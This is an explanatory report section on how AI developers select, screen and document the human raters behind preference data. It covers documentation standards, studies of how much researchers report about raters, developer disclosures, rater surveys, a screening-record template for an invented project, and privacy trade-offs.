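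The law may also limit how a company uses demographic traits in hiring. The InstructGPT team said it could not legally select contractors by these traits, yet Google's researchers set age and ethnicity quotas for paid contractors in the United States. The companies may have arranged the work or interpreted the law differently, so a developer needs legal advice for each country. A developer that cannot select people by demographic traits may still be able to advertise more widely, make its software easier to use, translate its instructions and ask raters to volunteer demographic details after hiring. It could then see which groups are missing and, where the law allows, reweight the votes.

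A harder objection is that a representative pool will sometimes prefer something harmful. Most raters might approve of an insult aimed at a small minority, or enjoy a chatbot that pretends to be human even if this harms some users. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend training models to follow every preference they can learn, and Kirk and colleagues question whether all feedback is legitimate. But a developer can overrule raters without removing them. It can record that 60% of people liked the insult, publish a rule against such insults and train the model to follow it. Users could then see that the developer made the decision, and the data would still show how many people disagreed with it.

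## Documenting who the raters were and how they were chosen

In an earlier example, screening raters with an agreement test raised support for refusing to joke about a politician from 45% to 59%. Someone who downloads that dataset a few years later sees only the 59% and cannot tell how much of it came from the screening.

Developers reuse one another's data. Chalkidis notes that Meta trained Llama 2's reward models partly on public comparisons from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's summarising project had screened its raters for agreement with researchers and Anthropic's project had not, so Meta's data included votes from people chosen in quite different ways.

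To judge whose preferences a dataset holds, a later user needs to know:

- whether the developer asked raters for their own opinions or told them to apply a rule
- who applied, and how the developer reached them
- whom the developer rejected or dismissed, and why
- how much of the work each rater did
- how each rater voted on each item.

### What documentation standards ask for

Two 2018 proposals gave dataset creators a standard place to record information about raters. Data statements, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, describe the people who contributed to a language dataset. Datasheets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, cover all machine learning datasets. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend using either one to record how a developer recruited raters, what criteria it used to select them, how it assigned items to them and what it did to include different kinds of people.

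Prabhakaran and colleagues also distinguish four levels of detail in the labels themselves. They favour releasing individual votes, and raters' backgrounds too where a developer can do so responsibly. For the joke, a developer could release the winning output alone, the 59/41 split, each rater's votes under an anonymous number, or those votes along with the raters' backgrounds. The anonymous numbers would show whether the same people dissented on other contested items.

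*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a longer questionnaire for projects that use crowdsourced raters. It asks developers whether any perspectives would be harmful to include and, if so, how they screened them out. It also asks whether demographic traits affected selection, whether the pool includes the communities that the model may affect, and how the developer defined and checked quality. A developer who screened raters for their opinions and answers honestly has to disclose this rather than call it quality control.

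The researchers illustrate this with an invented project that rates how toxic tweets are. To exclude raters who take part in hateful online communities, the project team picks several tweets that its members all consider unambiguously toxic and rejects anyone who labels them differently. The team discloses this agreement test and its purpose, but not how many tweets it contained, how many candidates failed, or how they differed from those who passed. The questionnaire does not require these details, so a developer could complete all of it without giving a later user enough information to estimate the test's effect.

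### How much researchers report

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers that appeared in major publications on language processing between 2018 and 2025. An AI model extracted the details. On a smaller set of tasks, it matched the human coders' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, while two human coders working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time.

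Papers gave the source of their raters for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training raters for only 18.7%. The table compares how often they reported some details in the first and second halves of the period.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training of raters | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Screening of crowdsourced raters | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
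| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Reporting of raters' age and gender rose a lot from almost nothing, but over the whole period papers gave any information about raters' politics for only 15 tasks. Reporting of education rose partly because the coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts.

The figures for screening can also mislead, because researchers used crowdsourcing for 46.7% of tasks in the earlier period but only 25.0% in the later one, leaving fewer crowdsourced raters to screen. Among the tasks that used crowdsourcing, the share with some reported screening rose from about half to roughly two thirds. However, this category covers practices as different as requiring a 95% acceptance rate on past jobs and testing raters for agreement with the researchers.

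In 2022 the field's main conference organisation introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and raters. Overall reporting had been improving since 2018, and it continued to improve after 2022, but more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a large immediate improvement. They suggest it may have formalised habits researchers were already adopting.

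Some teams probably trained their raters without mentioning it, so a missing detail does not prove that a team skipped a step. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mentioned human ratings in their titles or abstracts, and those papers are likely to describe their raters more fully than others do.

### What AI developers stopped disclosing

Those papers are mostly academic, and few of their tasks involved comparing outputs. The main source on the preference data behind well-known chat assistants is Chalkidis's survey of six model families, which covers documents released up to August 2025.

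| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Number of raters, selection criteria, instructions and a survey of backgrounds | Nothing more on selection from GPT-4 onwards |
| Anthropic's Claude | Sources of raters, light vetting and a survey of backgrounds | A general statement that outside platforms engage and manage workers |
| Meta's Llama | Four screening tests, but no number of raters or backgrounds | Nothing on selection |
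| Google's Gemini | A statement that "certain" projects consider gender, age and ethnic diversity | Nothing more on selection |
| Google's Gemma | Nothing on selection | Nothing on selection |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing on selection | Nothing on selection |

Chalkidis thinks three factors matter more than commercial secrecy, an obvious explanation. Developers now devote their reports to reasoning and other new abilities, they may have changed little about how they collect human feedback, and they generate much of their training data with AI models.

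### What two surveys of raters reveal

OpenAI's disclosure about InstructGPT is one of the fullest from a major developer. The company sent its roughly 40 raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a degree.

This is enough to rule out describing the raters as a cross-section of American adults, or of the world's. But the percentages represent very few people. They are consistent with 18 answers to the nationality question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About 22 raters therefore gave no nationality. Americans could have made up anywhere from 7.5% of the team, if none of those 22 was American, to 62.5%, if all of them were.

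The raters who replied to the survey may also have differed from those who did not. All 19 respondents said they were glad they had done the work, perhaps partly because unhappy raters did not reply.

Such tables are also easy to misread. Chalkidis describes 53% of the raters as based in Southeast Asia, but this figure comes from the question about ethnicity, and the published results do not include where anyone lived. Of the nationalities listed, only Filipino is Southeast Asian. The list of ethnicities had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi and Indian raters probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the nearest one.

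Anthropic surveyed the raters for its 2022 project as well. They all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. Men and women were about equally represented, roughly 80% of the raters were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

A survey like this also counts each person once, no matter how much work they did. Anthropic gave its most important tasks to a group of about 30 people, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk raters usually produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. If the two halves differed in age or education, even an accurate survey of the group would give a poor picture of who made the comparisons. Because the replies were anonymous, nobody can now match them to the comparisons to correct for this.

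OpenAI's agreement test may have narrowed the range of opinions among raters of every nationality. The two surveys leave out this test, so a reader can't infer from them alone that OpenAI's more international team held a wider range of opinions.

### Differences within groups

Even a complete demographic table would leave out most of what makes raters disagree. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) calculated the correlation between GPT-4's safety judgements and those of each of 112 raters in the DICES dataset. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters. Within the ten groups defined by race and gender, it ranged from 0.075 for Latinx women to 0.132 for Asian men.

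If race and gender explained most of the variation, scores would have been much more similar within each group than across the whole pool. GPT-4's labels serve a similar purpose here to a research team's reference answers. The result suggests that a candidate's race and gender would be of little help in predicting whether that person would pass an agreement test based on those labels. The study was too small to show whether the groups differed on average, so it does not prove that demographics are irrelevant.

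A later user may not be able to fill the gaps reliably by asking an AI model how the missing people would have voted. Movva and colleagues tried something similar when they asked GPT-4 which of two ethnic groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need real votes to check them.

The researchers suggest recording traits more relevant to the task, such as a rater's past experience of online harm. For the joke about the politician, a developer can use the unscored questions described earlier, which ask candidates what they prefer.

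### A record of the screening

Anyone who later uses the data needs a record of the screening test as well as a description of the raters who passed it. The table below is a template, filled in for an invented project in which a developer collected 60,000 comparisons for a chat assistant.

| What to record | Invented project |
|---|---|
| Purpose and target population | Raters' own preferences, to represent adults in Australia |
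| Recruitment | Advertisements on two freelancing websites, with payment for taking the test |
| Numbers tested and passed | 400 tested, 240 passed (60%) |
| Test items | 40 two-choice items: 24 factual, 10 on written rules and 6 contested |
| Threshold | 32 matches out of 40 |
| Authors of the reference answers | Three of the developer's researchers, by majority vote; they were split on 3 of the first 34 items and 4 of the 6 contested ones |
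| Pass rates by age | Under 35: 136 of 220 (62%); 35 to 54: 70 of 120 (58%); 55 and over: 34 of 60 (57%) |
| Pass rates by gender | Women: 125 of 208 (60%); men: 115 of 192 (60%) |
| Pass rates by opinion, from an unscored question | Preferred the joke: 101 of 200 (51%); preferred the refusal: 139 of 200 (70%) |
| Training and feedback | Written rules before the test; no feedback on contested items |
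| Later dismissals | 12 for failing attention questions; 6 for disagreeing with the researchers, of whom 5 had preferred the joke |
| Work per rater | The busiest 24 raters made 45% of the comparisons |
| Individual answers | Every vote and test answer under a random number, including the test answers of candidates who failed |

The candidates were evenly split over the joke, but only 42% of those who passed the test preferred it. The test therefore lowered the share who preferred the joke by about 8 percentage points, or between 4 and 12 after allowing for chance. The pass rates by age and gender would reassure most readers despite this shift.

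The threshold helps explain why, since candidates could miss at most eight of the 40 items. Those who agreed with the researchers on all six contested items could miss eight of the other 34, while those who disagreed on all six could miss only two.

With the individual test answers, a later user could rescore the test without the contested items and see whether the 8-point shift disappears. The user could not recover the comparisons the rejected candidates would have made, but would know that the dataset is a poor guide to opinion on political humour, though it may still be fine for factual accuracy. The record also shows that the developer dismissed six people for disagreeing with its researchers, even though it wanted raters' own preferences.

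Dismissals also need a clear record because published rater counts can differ. DICES reports 104 raters after removals, but Movva and colleagues count 112 for the same 350 conversations. A list of rater IDs, with the date and reason for each removal, would let readers work out which raters each analysis includes.

If an AI judge makes some of the comparisons, the developer should record whose labels it used to test the judge. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's exact model and version, instructions and settings.

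A developer that plans ahead can complete the template with little work, because running the test produces most of the entries. A developer that did not ask an unscored question or collect demographic details can still report how many people it tested, how many passed, the passing threshold, the kinds of items and who wrote the reference answers.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Díaz and colleagues warn that demographic details may make raters identifiable even when the developer doesn't intend it. OpenAI's survey had three options for gender, six for age and five for education, and the replies covered ten nationalities. That allows 900 combinations, so most people in a team of 40 would have a unique one. A published file linking these traits to votes could let a former colleague look up how the team's only Zimbabwean rater voted on a political question.

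Developers can reduce this risk by using broad age bands, merging small groups and keeping backgrounds in a separate file from votes. However, merging may hide the group that the test affected most. Totals can also reveal individual results. If four members of a small community take a test and the developer publishes a pass rate of 0%, everyone who knows them learns that they failed. A reasonable compromise is to publish figures for larger groups and let an outside auditor examine the detailed records under a confidentiality agreement.

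Some information may be too dangerous to collect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that researchers should not respond to calls for better reporting by gathering sensitive details that are unnecessary or unsafe. An unscored question about the joke is less intrusive than a question about party membership, and it measures the relevant opinion more directly. The developer can publish the totals without releasing individual answers.

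Candidates who fail the test deserve particular care because the developer wants to keep their answers but won't hire them. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. A developer should pay everyone who takes the test, tell them beforehand what it will keep and publish, and let them withdraw their answers.

Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Candidates could memorise a test that is still in use, so a developer may want to publish sample items first and the rest after retiring the test. The comparisons are expensive, and a competitor could train on them. Of the six model families Chalkidis surveyed, only Claude had a public preference dataset, with about 160,000 comparisons from the 2022 project.

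These reasons apply much less to the screening record. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that 240 of 400 candidates passed, or that three employees wrote the reference answers. Some companies may worry more that unequal pass rates would bring bad publicity or a discrimination claim. That worry is a reason to involve an auditor early, because later users of the data need to know about unequal pass rates more than anything else in the record.

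If a developer discloses nothing about its screening, a later user can still check the factual comparisons against outside sources. The user can't check contested items this way, and should not cite the votes on them as evidence of what the public prefers.
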